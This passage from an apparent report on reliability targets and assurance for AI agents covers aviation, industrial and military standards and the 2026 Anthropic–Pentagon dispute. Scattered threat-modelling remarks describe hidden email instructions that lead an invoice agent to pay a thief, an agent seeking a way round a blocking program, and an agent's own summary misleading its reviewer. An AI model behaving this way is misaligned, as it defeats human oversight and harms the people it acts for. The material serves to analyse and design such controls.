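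Nobody yet has good estimates for the individual layers, partly because the steps of an agent's run are not independent trials. Uncertainty in each layer's estimate widens the uncertainty in the total. If the same language model works inside several layers, one misleading prompt could defeat them all. A new model or a lasting change in the environment requires new estimates. The architecture also covers only one agent at a time. Its user layer checks that a person authorised the request, but it can't verify instructions or claims from other agents. The paper ranks covering multiple agents as the most important extension once the single-agent problems are solved.

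### The human reviewer as a channel

When no program can judge an agent's output, operators usually add a person. That person is another channel with a failure probability, and nuclear engineers have published estimates of it. Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann (1983), in their handbook of human reliability analysis for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, estimated how often a checker misses someone else's error:

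| Type of check | Probability of missing the error |
|---|---|
| Routine check without written materials | 0.2 |
| Routine check with written materials | 0.1 |
| One-off check with something to put the checker on alert | 0.05 |
| Check that requires active work, such as taking a special measurement | 0.01 |

These figures rely heavily on expert judgement and describe power-station staff of the time, so they give only a sense of scale for people who review agents. A routine reviewer who misses one error in ten is at the weakest edge of SIL 1. To catch 99% of wrong payments, the reviewer would probably have to do something active, such as typing the account number from the original invoice instead of looking at the agent's version and clicking "approve".

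A second reviewer helps less than multiplication suggests. Swain and Guttmann supplied formulas for the chance that a second person fails once the first has failed, depending on how closely their work is linked. If each reviewer alone misses 10% of errors, the pair misses:

| Dependence between the reviewers | Errors that both miss |
|---|---|
| None | 1.0% |
| Low | 1.5% |
| Moderate | 2.3% |
| High | 5.5% |
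| Complete | 10% |

Two colleagues are unlikely to be in the top row if they read the same summary and each knows the other will check it. The agent and its reviewer can be linked in the same way. If the agent writes the summary the reviewer relies on, one false sentence can cause both the bad action and its approval.

Reviewers also change their behaviour when a machine is usually right. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a well-known tendency for people either to ignore automation or to trust it completely. *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka and colleagues, 1999) reports a simulated flight task in which some participants had a computer aid that was highly but not perfectly reliable. Those participants missed events that the aid failed to report, and followed its wrong advice even when fully reliable instruments contradicted it. People without the aid did better on the monitoring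 task.

Good information doesn't always correct a mistaken belief. In 1989, a fan blade broke in the left engine of a British Midland Boeing 737, and smoke entered the cabin. The pilots shut down the right engine because it supplied the cabin air in earlier versions of the aircraft, which they knew. Several instruments correctly indicated a problem with the left engine. That engine then failed, and 47 people died in the crash near Kegworth. A reviewer who has accepted an agent's account of a situation may likewise keep believing it despite evidence against it.

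High volume makes these problems worse. At 30 seconds each, 10,000 invoices a day would take more than 80 hours to review. If one in 1,000 is wrong, a reviewer who looks at a few hundred a day will often see no errors and has little reason to expect one. It makes more sense to have people review only the few actions that are irreversible and that no program can check, and to show them the source documents before the agent's recommendation.

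An operator can also measure the reviewer's miss rate. Airports insert images of weapons into X-ray scans of real luggage and record how many the screeners find. A company could similarly plant wrong account numbers among its invoices. By the rule for clean trials, its reviewers would have to catch 299 planted errors in a row to support a miss rate below 1% with 95% confidence. The planted errors would also have to be as plausible as the agent's own.

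## Development assurance and safety cases in place of a measured rate

Certifiers accept flight software without a measured failure rate if its developers have met the objectives of DO-178C. A developer who can't run a billion trials of an agent might hope to get approval the same way. Rabanser, Kapoor and three colleagues proposed a similar approach in Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026). They told the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation that adapting DO-178C, IEC 61508 and nuclear risk assessment to agents would fill a gap in current guidance. They did not explain how a language model would meet DO-178C's objectives, which assume that people wrote the software deliberately, piece by piece.

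### DO-178C's demands applied to a language model

For the most critical software, such as a flight computer's program, developers must trace each requirement to the lines of code that implement it, and each line back to a requirement. A language model has billions of weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and nobody can trace an individual weight to a requirement. Nor can anyone identify which weights implement the depot's rule that urgent medical requests go to the urgent queue. The depot can put the rule in the agent's instructions, but instructions are only part of the model's input, and the model may not follow them. In a paper for Asia-Pacific aviation regulators, EASA (2026) acknowledged that requirements passed down from the system level may not fully describe the behaviour of a system that learns from data.

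DO-178C also requires a check that the tests have exercised the code's structure. Level A software needs modified condition/decision coverage, in which the tests show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. For example, if a program acts when A is true and either B or C is true, the three conditions have eight combinations, but four well-chosen tests are enough.

The program that runs a language model is mostly multiplication and addition, with few branches. A few ordinary prompts would run nearly all of its code but tell the developer almost nothing about how the model will respond to the next prompt. A tester could instead count how many artificial neurons the tests activate, but the model's behaviour depends on combinations of activations, and there are too many to test. Coverage also can't expose a model's unwanted abilities, because they aren't in separate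 branches the way unneeded code is.

Those unwanted abilities make it hard to meet the demand that software have no unintended function. Developers must remove code that serves no requirement. If they deliberately keep code that a particular aircraft won't use, they must show that it can't run by accident. The depot needs its model only to choose a queue, but the same weights can write poems, produce computer code and imitate an officer. Nobody knows how to delete those abilities cleanly or prove that no request will trigger them. The depot can make most of them harmless by giving the agent no action except choosing a queue. The conventional software around the model enforces that restriction, and developers can assure that software in the usual way.

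Of the development assurance practices, change control carries over best to language models. A company that holds the weights can use a digital fingerprint of the weight file to confirm that the installed version is the one it tested. Working out what a change affects is harder. In conventional code, a developer can trace which functions depend on the edited lines and focus retesting on them. Retraining can alter billions of weights at once, so the developer has no sound basis for exempting any behaviour from retesting.

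IEC 61508 poses similar difficulties. In *AI Hallucination Cases*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, Ladkin (2025) wrote that nobody he knew who was working on the standard's third edition could see how a deep neural network would meet Part 3, which covers software. He was equally dismissive of code written by a language model, because Part 3 has more than 50 documentation requirements and he doubted that anyone would believe a model's claim to have met them.

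Other people could still do that work on code the model writes. According to EASA's paper, a tool may not need approval if someone fully and independently verifies its output. A coding agent could therefore draft a flight-control program without being approved itself, if engineers then put the program through DO-178C. The exemption does not cover an agent that acts on its own output.

### Standards for systems that learn

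EASA proposes learning assurance as a substitute for tracing code, relying instead on evidence about the data and the training process. Under the main expectations quoted in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, developers must define the conditions in which the system will operate and show that the training, validation and test data represent them. They must also record where the data came from and keep the data sets independent of one another. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an essay on EASA's latest guidance, the agency treats the defined operating conditions, called the operational design domain, as a proxy for traceability. The developer can say that an output occurred within declared and tested conditions, even without knowing which rule produced it.

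This approach suits a camera system that recognises runways, because its developer can collect images of runways in rain, in fog and at night. But a general-purpose language model is trained on a very large body of text that nobody selected for use in a supply depot. A company that rents the model usually can't inspect that text or rule out that it contained the test questions. Even for narrower systems, *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) notes that EASA has set objectives but has not issued regulatory guidelines on the tools and methods for meeting them.

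On 10 November 2025, EASA put these ideas into draft rules, NPA 2025-07, which it describes as aviation's response to the EU's AI Act. The draft covers AI that assists people (Level 1) and AI that decides or acts automatically under human oversight (Level 2), but not AI that operates with little or no real-time human involvement (Level 3). The depot's sorting agent could fit Level 2 if a clerk supervised it. The headquarters' planning agent would probably fall under Level 3 if it issued orders without an officer's approval.

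The draft rules limit how critical an AI system may be and bar learning during operation, so developers would have to train updates offline and introduce them through a documented change process. *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, a summary on the drone-training site 120magl, reports that the rules exclude any system whose failure could be catastrophic and classify the likelihood of hazards per operating hour, with "extremely improbable" again meaning less than one in a billion. These figures apply to hazards, and the assurance level then determines how much work the developer must do, much as in conventional aviation.

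Unmanned Airspace reports that EASA's draft covers supervised and unsupervised learning, and that EASA will extend it to generative AI later. A second proposal, planned for 2026, would connect the general rules to existing aviation regulations, but in September EASA did not list it among its recent work.

Non-binding guidance has gone further. EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 of its AI Concept Paper in June and took comments until 12 August. It adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and Level 3 systems. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, it also covers large language models, with strict limits on how critical their use may be. The proposal would let a developer drop one assurance level if the AI makes operations safer overall, but never for the most catastrophic failure conditions.

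EASA accepts that nobody can check every behaviour of a learning system and tries to keep the remaining uncertainty within stated bounds. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants a stricter rule. It told Halldale that systems whose decision-making people can't understand or track are unsuitable for safety-critical use. That rule would exclude a language model however well it performed within EASA's bounds.

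Outside EASA, SAE International and its European counterpart EUROCAE have a joint committee on a machine-learning process standard, ARP6983/ED-324. ISO and IEC published a technical report for industrial systems, TR 5469, in 2024. It sorts AI technology into three classes: one that existing safety standards can handle, one that needs additional methods, and one for which no adequate methods are known. A large language model with broad duties would probably belong in the last class. Ladkin pointed out that TR 5469 was "just a report", and said in July 2025 that experts were drafting a much more detailed document, ISO/IEC 22440, on using neural networks enclosed in other software that provides protection. ISO/PAS 8800, also from 2024, extends the car industry's existing safety standards to AI.

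| Document | Does it set a failure rate for the model? | Does it admit generative or continually updated models? |
|---|---|---|
| NPA 2025-07 | No, but it classifies hazards by likelihood per hour | Generative models later; no learning in operation; offline updates through controlled change |
| ARP6983/ED-324 | No, it is a process standard | Drafts focus on models trained offline and then frozen |
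| ISO/IEC TR 5469 and 22440 | Not in TR 5469; IEC 61508's bands apply to the whole safety function | TR 5469 offers no established route for technology without adequate methods |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | No, developers derive targets for the vehicle function | Written for functions in production cars, not general-purpose agents |

### A safety case for the fuel-order limit

A developer who can't satisfy a fixed list of objectives can instead present a safety case, which sets out one specific claim, the assumptions it depends on and the evidence for it in a form that an independent reviewer can check. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) recommended this approach for critical software in general and did not accept a good development process as sufficient evidence. Factory inspectors can judge a batch from a sample because the items are nearly identical, but software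 teams rarely make the same thing twice, and even the best teams can produce a seriously flawed program.

For the headquarters' fuel-order program, the claim is that no order above the limit leaves headquarters without an officer's approval. It depends on four smaller claims, each with its own kind of evidence. The doubts in the last column are invented.

| Smaller claim | Evidence | Assessor's doubt |
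|---|---|---|
| Every fuel order goes through the blocking program | Architecture: network rules and attempts to get round them | 1% |
| The program blocks every unapproved order above the limit | Analysis of the code, supported by tests | 0.1% |
| Only an officer can issue an approval | Access controls and security tests | 1% |
| The installed program is the one that engineers analysed | Process: version records | 0.1% |

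The chance that at least one of the smaller claims is false can't exceed the sum of the doubts, 2.2%, however the claims are related. The assessor can therefore be at least 97.8% confident in the main claim. If one in every 100 orders the agent produces is oversized and unapproved, the probability that any given order is both faulty in this way and gets through is at most 10⁻² × 0.022, or 2.2 × 10⁻⁴. The earlier estimate of 10⁻⁵ counted only the doubt about the program. Almost all the remaining doubt is about ways to bypass the program, so the headquarters should spend its next month on network rules and access controls rather than further proofs about the code.

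Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the agent's bad orders are independent of whether a way round the program exists. An agent that looks for another route when the program blocks its order would violate this condition. The actual probability would then be higher than the product, and the assessor would need evidence from tests that let the agent look for a way round.

The calculation also makes the doubts look more exact than they are, because an assessor can rarely justify choosing 1% over 2%. Some assessors therefore prefer to list specific reasons why each claim might be false and keep the safety case open until someone has answered them. A reviewer learns more from finding a specific gap, such as an ordering account that nobody monitors, than from the percentage.

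The committee wanted the safety case to cover people as well. If a claim depends on officers reading orders before approving them, the evidence must include an estimate of how often they do. The committee also warned about accidental systems, which organisations create without realising it. A dozen separately designed medical devices attached to one patient form such a system, because each affects the patient's body and therefore the other devices' readings. An operator can create the same kind of system in an afternoon by connecting an agent to one more database, and the old safety case won't cover it.

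Engineers can also write a safety case to justify a decision already made. In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the people responsible for its safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway, and that the case had missed the hazard that destroyed the aircraft. A safety case is harder to misuse in this way if outsiders can afford to check it, and the National Research Council's rule of thumb is that reviewing a case should cost no more than a tenth of what it cost to build.

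### Whether the argument needs probabilities

Nuclear engineers combine the parts of such an argument numerically through probabilistic risk assessment. They estimate how often something starts to go wrong, multiply by the probability that each safeguard fails given that the earlier ones have, and add up the results for every path to harm. Suppose an invoice agent receives 50 emails a year with hidden instructions to pay a thief. It obeys one in 50, and a payment check misses one in 1,000 of the resulting payments:

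50 × 1/50 × 1/1,000 = 0.001 wrong payments a year

That is one every 1,000 years. If thieves learn that the agent sometimes obeys and send 5,000 emails a year, the rate rises to one every ten years, even though neither the agent nor the check has changed.

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto et al., 2025) proposes a version of probabilistic risk assessment for general-purpose AI. Assessors work through a taxonomy of the system's aspects, such as its capabilities and domain knowledge, and trace how each could lead to harm in society. They assign bands of likelihood and severity, record the evidence and assumptions behind them, and combine the estimates in a risk report card. When data are scarce, broad bands reflect the uncertainty better than a single figure, but they are still expert judgements, and the combined estimate omits any path to harm that the assessors did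 not think of.

Nancy Leveson, who ran the 1986 experiment with John Knight on separately written programs, rejects much of this approach. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), she argues that reliability and safety are different properties, and that making software more reliable may do little for safety. One of her examples is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999. Its software most likely mistook vibration from the unfolding legs for touchdown and shut down the engines too early. The legs and the software both did what their designers had specified, so measuring the failure rate of either would not have revealed the danger. Leveson wants analysts to look for unsafe control actions, such as a command that comes too early or not at all, and to design constraints that prevent them.

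Defenders of probability can accept the example without accepting her conclusion. Littlewood and Strigini define failure by its effect on the user, and by that definition the lander failed. A realistic simulation that included the vibration would have counted the crash as a failure. Ashmore's argument also applies to anyone who refuses to give a number. A regulator who approves a system has judged its risk low enough, and a stated estimate at least lets others challenge that judgement. The National Research Council took a middle position, wanting claims stated "preferably in quantitative terms" but denying that any simple metric could sum up a system's dependability.

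The disagreement matters more for the headquarters' planning agent than for the depot's sorting agent, because testers can run the sorting agent on last year's requests but have no such record for the planning agent. An assessor could still estimate the probability that a plan leads to disaster, but the estimate would mostly reflect what that assessor could imagine. Leveson's search for unsafe commands would give the headquarters more to act on, including orders to block and approvals to require.

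### From benchmark scores to integrity levels

Adam (2026) tries to link agents' test scores directly to safety integrity levels (SILs) in *HB-Eval*, an unreviewed preprint. It reports 14,000 evaluations on tasks such as checking drug interactions and allocating emergency crews. About 80% of the trials included an injected fault, such as corrupted information or a broken tool. Adam sorted models into three tiers, each with a minimum success rate and several other requirements, and matched the tiers to SILs. The table's last two columns compare those success rates with IEC 61508's bands for failure on demand.

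| Tier | Success rate required | SIL that Adam assigns | Failure probability at the threshold | SIL for that probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Above 60% | Uncertain to SIL 1 | 0.4 | None |
| 2 | Above 80% | SIL 1–2 | 0.2 | None |
| 3 | Above 95% | SIL 2–3 | 0.05 | SIL 1 |

A model at the Tier 3 threshold fails five times as often as SIL 2 allows (1%) and 50 times as often as SIL 3 allows (0.1%).

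Adam could reply that many of these failures would be harmless and that real faults are rarer than the injected ones. A 5% failure rate would meet the SIL 3 limit if no more than one failure in 50 were dangerous. *HB-Eval* doesn't estimate that share, and Adam acknowledges that the mix of faults doesn't represent any real deployment and that no hazard analysis connects the tasks to real dangers. The sample is also too small for the highest grade. Each model had about 1,000 trials, and by the 3/p rule even zero failures would show only that the failure probability is below 0.3%, which is SIL 2.

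The tier assignments don't follow Adam's own rules. Tier 1 requires a success rate above 60%, but it includes GPT-4o, which succeeded in 45.9% of trials, and Llama-3.3-70B, which succeeded in 42.2%. The table lists a 99% probability that Llama's true rate is above its threshold, but under the stated formula, the probability that it exceeds 60% is practically zero. The table also lists a 91% probability that Claude 3.5 Sonnet's true rate is above 80%, but its observed rate was 79.5%, and the formula gives a probability of about one in three for 1,000 trials.

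Adam defends the study's reliability figures mainly by arguing that two separate methods agreed on an overall success rate of about 36%. But the five models tested with the second method had success rates of 73.0%, 70.9%, 61.4%, 44.2% and 32.1%, which average 56%. Adam also states that the two methods shared no models, although Llama-3.3-70B appears in both, with 42.2% in the first and 32.1% in the second.

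Adam describes the SIL mapping as guidance on evidence, not as certification, and accepts that a SIL also requires the standard's development process. No model reached Tier 2 or 3, so the errors gave no model a high grade. But a developer who adopted the thresholds could still present an agent that fails one task in 20 as suitable for a SIL 3 function.

One of the study's smaller experiments may be more useful. Adam reran 100 failed runs each from GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a reminder of the task's constraints before the prompt, and 85 of the GPT-4o runs and 92 of the Claude runs passed. Adam describes no control group rerun without the reminder, so some might have passed anyway. Many of the original failures broke explicit limits, such as a vehicle's maximum load. A guard could reject such plans, and engineers could assess the guard under IEC 61508 without assigning the model a SIL.

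## Numerical targets in military systems and military agents

American weapons programmes use the US Department of Defense's system safety standard, *MIL-STD-882E*, instead of assigning SILs. The standard has its own severity categories and probability figures for hazards, and a separate procedure for assessing software, which uses no probabilities. Anyone who wants a numerical target for a military agent can start from these rules, which defence engineers already use.

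### Hazards and software in MIL-STD-882E

The standard has four severity categories. A catastrophic mishap could kill someone, cause permanent total disability or cost at least $10 million. A critical one could cause permanent partial disability, put three or more people in hospital or cost at least $1 million. Marginal mishaps cost someone working days or at least $100,000, and negligible ones do less harm than that. Engineers combine the severity with a probability level to find the risk:

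| Probability over the life of one item | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent: 10⁻¹ or more | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable: 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional: 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote: 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻³ | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable: below 10⁻⁶ | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

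A sixth level, "eliminated", is for hazards that can no longer occur. The figures come from an appendix of examples, and a programme may set its own. Any risk in the table can be accepted, but its level determines who has to accept it: the programme manager for medium and low risks, a more senior official for serious ones, and the service's top acquisition official for high ones.

According to 2005 slides from the National Defense Industrial Association (NDIA), a committee chose the figures. The committee had too few levels to separate them all by a factor of ten, so it jumped from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁶, a figure from munitions work that had seemed unattainable. Aviation's 10⁻⁹, by contrast, started from an accident record.

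The military limit also applies over an item's life, whereas the civil limit applies per hour. If an aircraft flies 5,000 hours in its life, a probability of 10⁻⁶ over that life is 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, which is stricter than the civil limit. An agent has no obvious equivalent of an item's life. Suppose the depot's sorting agent handles 500 requests a day and gets a new model every 90 days. The 10⁻⁶ limit allows one failure in 45 billion requests if each version counts as an item, but one in a million if each request does.

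For software, the standard takes another approach because, in a passage that the testing-tool vendor LDRA quotes, its reliability "cannot be estimated in the same manner as hardware". Engineers instead judge how much control the software has. Control and severity together give a criticality index from 1, the most demanding, to 5:

| Software control category | What the software does | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
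|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Controls hazardous equipment, with no possibility of safe intervention | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | Leaves time for an independent safeguard to intervene, or shows information that an operator must act on at once | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3. Redundant fault-tolerant | Issues commands that something else must complete, or informs critical decisions, with several independent safeguards | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
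| 4. Influential | Gives safety-related information, but nobody has to act on it to avoid a mishap | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5. No safety impact | Neither controls nor informs anything that affects safety | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The index sets the level of rigour, which is the minimum work the programme must do. Index 1 requires analysis of the requirements, architecture, design and code, along with in-depth safety testing. Index 2 drops the code analysis, index 3 also drops the design analysis, and index 4 requires only safety testing. According to NDIA slides on the procedure, engineers who complete the tasks use the results to reassess the hazard. If they don't complete the tasks, the programme must record a default risk of high for index 1, serious for index 2, medium for index 3 and low for index 4.

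An agent in category 1 or 2 whose failure could kill someone therefore needs an analysis of its code. Engineers can analyse the program that runs the model, but not the weights that determine what the model does. A programme that reported this gap accurately would record a high risk, and the top acquisition official would have to decide whether to accept it. Adding several independent safeguards could move the agent to category 3, which requires an analysis of the design but not of the code. Under the standard, as in Bloomfield and Rushby, the favoured solution is to give the hard-to-assess component less authority.

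These tables date from the 2012 edition. AcqNotes' *MIL-STD-882E System Safety* dates the current edition to 27 September 2023 and notes that programmes must assess hazards from AI and autonomous weapons. A 2024 NDIA presentation identifies that edition as 882E with Change 1, part of a Pentagon plan to reduce civilian harm. GlobalSpec's *Standard Practice for System Safety* (1996), a catalogue entry for an older edition, listed nothing newer in its document history as of 1 September 2026.

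Military aviation authorities also use the civil development assurance levels. In *Aviation Software*, Australia's Defence Aviation Safety Authority assigns a level according to the worst credible failure condition and has developers meet the matching objectives of DO-178C. The document states that nobody can characterise software risks in terms of likelihood. It also says that American practice can combine MIL-STD-882E for the system with DO-178C for the software, and that the UK Ministry of Defence accepts the civil standards for both. An agent on a military aircraft would therefore face much the same obstacles as one on a civil aircraft.

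### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), covers weapons that select and engage targets without further human intervention. It requires realistic testing that gives "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work as expected against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must stay within the time, area and other limits its commander intended. If it cannot, it must stop or request operator input. It must also be robust enough to minimise the probability and consequences of failures.

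Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. Exceptions include supervised systems that defend bases and crewed vehicles or ships against sudden attack. The officials must also review a later version if its algorithms, missions, environment, targets or expected countermeasures differ so much that the earlier approval no longer covers it. A supplier could easily trigger this review by replacing the model inside an autonomous weapon.

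Under the directive, the under secretary for research and engineering oversees the establishment of "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability" for autonomy in weapons, but the directive gives no figure for an acceptable failure rate. The under secretary also oversees "concrete, testable requirements" for all the non-AI elements of a weapon. For AI, the directive calls for testable ways to implement the department's ethical principles. One principle is that an AI capability must have explicit, well-defined uses and be tested within them, which is close to requiring an operational design domain. To comply, a general-purpose agent would have to be limited to a much narrower set of uses.

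Many military agents fall outside the directive. It excludes cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms and anything that isn't a weapon system, so it doesn't cover the depot's sorting agent or the headquarters' supply planner. It probably doesn't cover an agent that only recommends targets to an officer either. *Defining Autonomy*, from the think tank Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), proposes closing this gap by treating the whole kill chain, from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system.

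Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* observes that some weapons can operate fully autonomously but count as semi-autonomous because of doctrine and policy alone. If tests of such a weapon cover only the mode with human approval, a policy change could put it into use in an untested mode without any change to its software.

As of March 2026, the latest revision of the directive dated from January 2023 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). On 5 June, President Trump signed NSPM-11, a memorandum that ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year (Mondaq, *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement*). The update was due by 3 September, but by early October the Pentagon did not appear to have published one. It also had not publicly applied the directive to a language-model agent.

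The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill would write the directive's review process into law and specify criteria for testing, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The standard quoted in the article is again to "minimize failures", without a rate. The bill would also create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. This repository could support an estimated failure rate only if the services also recorded how often they used each system.

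### A human operator as the standard

The roboticist Ronald Arkin has long argued that an autonomous weapon only needs to be better than people, not perfect. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), he pointed out that robots don't act out of fear or anger and need not shoot first to protect themselves. He also cited an army survey in which fewer than half of American soldiers and marines in Iraq agreed that all noncombatants deserved dignity and respect. On this view, a machine's demonstrated error rate should determine where it may act, and refusing to use one that makes fewer mistakes than people means more people die.

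Unlike a fixed target, a comparison with human performance doesn't require anyone to decide in the abstract how many wrongful deaths are acceptable. But it does require a measured human error rate for the same decisions, and published human error probabilities mostly describe other jobs, such as running power stations. Suppose people are wrong in 1% of cases and an agent in 0.5%. Testers would need about 4,700 cases for each to have an 80% chance of showing the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The result would also depend on whether the people were rested and had time to look at each case.

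An agent with a lower error rate than human analysts can still make more errors if it makes more decisions. If analysts propose 20 targets a day and 2% are wrong, they make 0.4 mistakes a day on average. An agent that proposes 200 a day with a 1% error rate makes two, five times as many. A comparison of error rates per decision therefore needs to be paired with a limit on the expected number of mistakes per day or per campaign.

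In 2003, the Patriot air defence system shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18 over Iraq, killing three aircrew. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later noted that 41,000 coalition flights and 60 Patriot deployments had created possibly millions of occasions for the system to observe a friendly aircraft. With so many occasions, even a very small probability of failure on each could be expected to produce some shootdowns.

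Agents and analysts with equal error rates can still pose different risks of a disaster, because copies of an agent tend to make the same mistake on the same day, while separate analysts mostly don't.

### Whether the armed forces are loosening their thresholds

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute object to letting AI developers influence what counts as safe enough. They trace accepted risk thresholds to Cold War analyses of nuclear systems. They argue that AI companies and some AI safety organisations have replaced established safety methods with ill-defined alternatives and used a supposed arms race to justify lower standards, a practice they call "safety revisionism". They propose holding foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind most agents, to the same assurance frameworks and risk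 thresholds as other defence systems.

In September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memo to speed up the fielding of counter-drone systems, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Under the memo, commanders should weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of use, and officials should issue interim approvals when testing points to low or manageable risk. The services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. The Arms Control Association reports that the Pentagon's budget request would also cut the office that oversees operational testing by two-thirds.

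Directive 3000.09 contains no numerical threshold, so none of this changes one. But an organisation can still lower its standard by accepting weaker evidence. If it accepts 300 clean trials instead of 2,995, for example, the tests support a limit of only about one failure in 100, rather than one in 1,000. The memo does apply to counter-drone systems, for which delay can kill people, and reusing a test result is sensible when the use is the same.

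Khlaaf and West's demand is also harder to satisfy than it sounds, because existing frameworks don't easily accommodate language models. Under MIL-STD-882E, a programme could leave the analysis incomplete, record a high risk and have an official accept that risk. It would then have followed the procedure without showing that the agent was reliable.

Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University and a former US Navy fighter pilot, would rule out that outcome. In *Prohibiting Generative AI in any Form of Weapon Control* (2025), she argues that generative models are too unreliable to control or direct any weapon, and that governments should forbid this use. A ban is easier to enforce than a failure rate, since an inspector only has to check whether the control system contains such a model. The ban would be harder to justify if a later model proved safer than the alternatives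 in a narrow role. It also needs to define what counts as controlling a weapon, because an agent that only ranks targets for an officer may still determine what the officer attacks.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Reliability became part of a public dispute in February 2026, when Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude models without restrictions. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote that leading AI systems are "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons", which he defined as weapons that select and engage targets with no human involved. He acknowledged that such weapons might later prove critical to national defence, and said the department had not accepted an offer of joint research to improve reliability.

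Unlike Cummings, Amodei treated reliability as something that could change. This implies that he would drop his reliability objection at some threshold, but he specified no failure rate or test. He also wanted proper oversight and guardrails, so a good test result alone might not have satisfied him.

The government replied that it wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Fortune's *Dario Amodei says he cannot in good conscience bow to Pentagon's demands* (2026) reports that Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell denied that the department wanted autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. In March, Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, which excluded its models from military contracts.

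A federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one on 25 September to uphold one of the Pentagon's designations of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. The majority cited the risk of AI models "shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail, according to Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). It reasoned that Anthropic could enforce its contractual limits through training, so the Pentagon could reasonably worry that a critical defence system might "fail to engage", as quoted in MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had meant the law for threats such as foreign sabotage, not for a US company that openly builds safety restrictions into its products. In August, a federal judge in California had struck down a parallel designation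 and found that the administration had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic.

Anthropic feared that a weapon would attack the wrong target, and the government feared that a system would not act when ordered. An agent could avoid the first failure entirely by never firing and the second by firing at everything, so a requirement for an autonomous weapon would need separate limits on wrong engagements and on failures to engage, measured on the same version in the same conditions. It would also have to specify whether a refusal that the developer trained into the model counts as a failure. The courts ruled on procurement law and retaliation and didn't have to settle these questions.

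### What war does to the evidence

An enemy can change what an agent encounters as well as attack its inputs directly. For example, a targeting-support agent might flag 95% of military vehicles and wrongly flag 5% of civilian ones. If half the vehicles on a road are military, 95% of its flags are correct. If the enemy withdraws most of its vehicles, so that only one in 100 is military, just 16% of the flags are correct and the rest are on civilian vehicles, even though the agent's error rates haven't changed. A commander who still expected 95% of the flags to be correct would trust them far too much.

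Realistic trials are also scarce. If an army gets 300 representative targeting decisions a year from its exercises, one year without an error would show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%. Showing that it is below 0.1% would take ten years without an error, and the supplier would replace the model many times in that period. Simulation can supply more trials, but its designers must guess how the next enemy will behave. Peacetime practice is most useful for functions that depend little on the enemy, such as copying coordinates correctly.

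After a strike, investigators may never learn whether the agent was right about the target. Suppose they can establish the facts for 600 of 1,000 attacked targets and find six errors. The error rate across all 1,000 could then be anywhere from 0.6%, if the agent was right about the other 400, to 40.6%, if it was wrong about all of them. The true rate is probably much closer to 0.6%, but investigators can't assume that the unverified strikes resemble the verified ones, because errors may be most common where investigators have the least access.

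Even the machine's role in a strike can be uncertain. In July 2026, a Russian drone killed three people at a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?*, citing a New York Times investigation, reports that operators apparently directed the drone to the station, where its software chose a specific target. Investigators inferred this from a computer and software in the wreckage, and believed the target was the station's propane tanks. To score the strike as a success or failure of the software, they would also need to know what the operators intended.

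Secrecy makes any resulting number harder to check. A force has good reason to classify its test data, since an enemy could learn from a list of failures how to cause them. Classified tasks are also less likely to have leaked into a model's training data, which makes them better tests than public benchmarks. But outside researchers can't look for wrong answer keys like those they found in τ-bench, and a supplier without clearance can't study the failures. Cleared assessors independent of the programme and the supplier could do that work. The force could also publish the definition of failure, the number of trials and the confidence level without revealing the cases.

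### A depot and a target list

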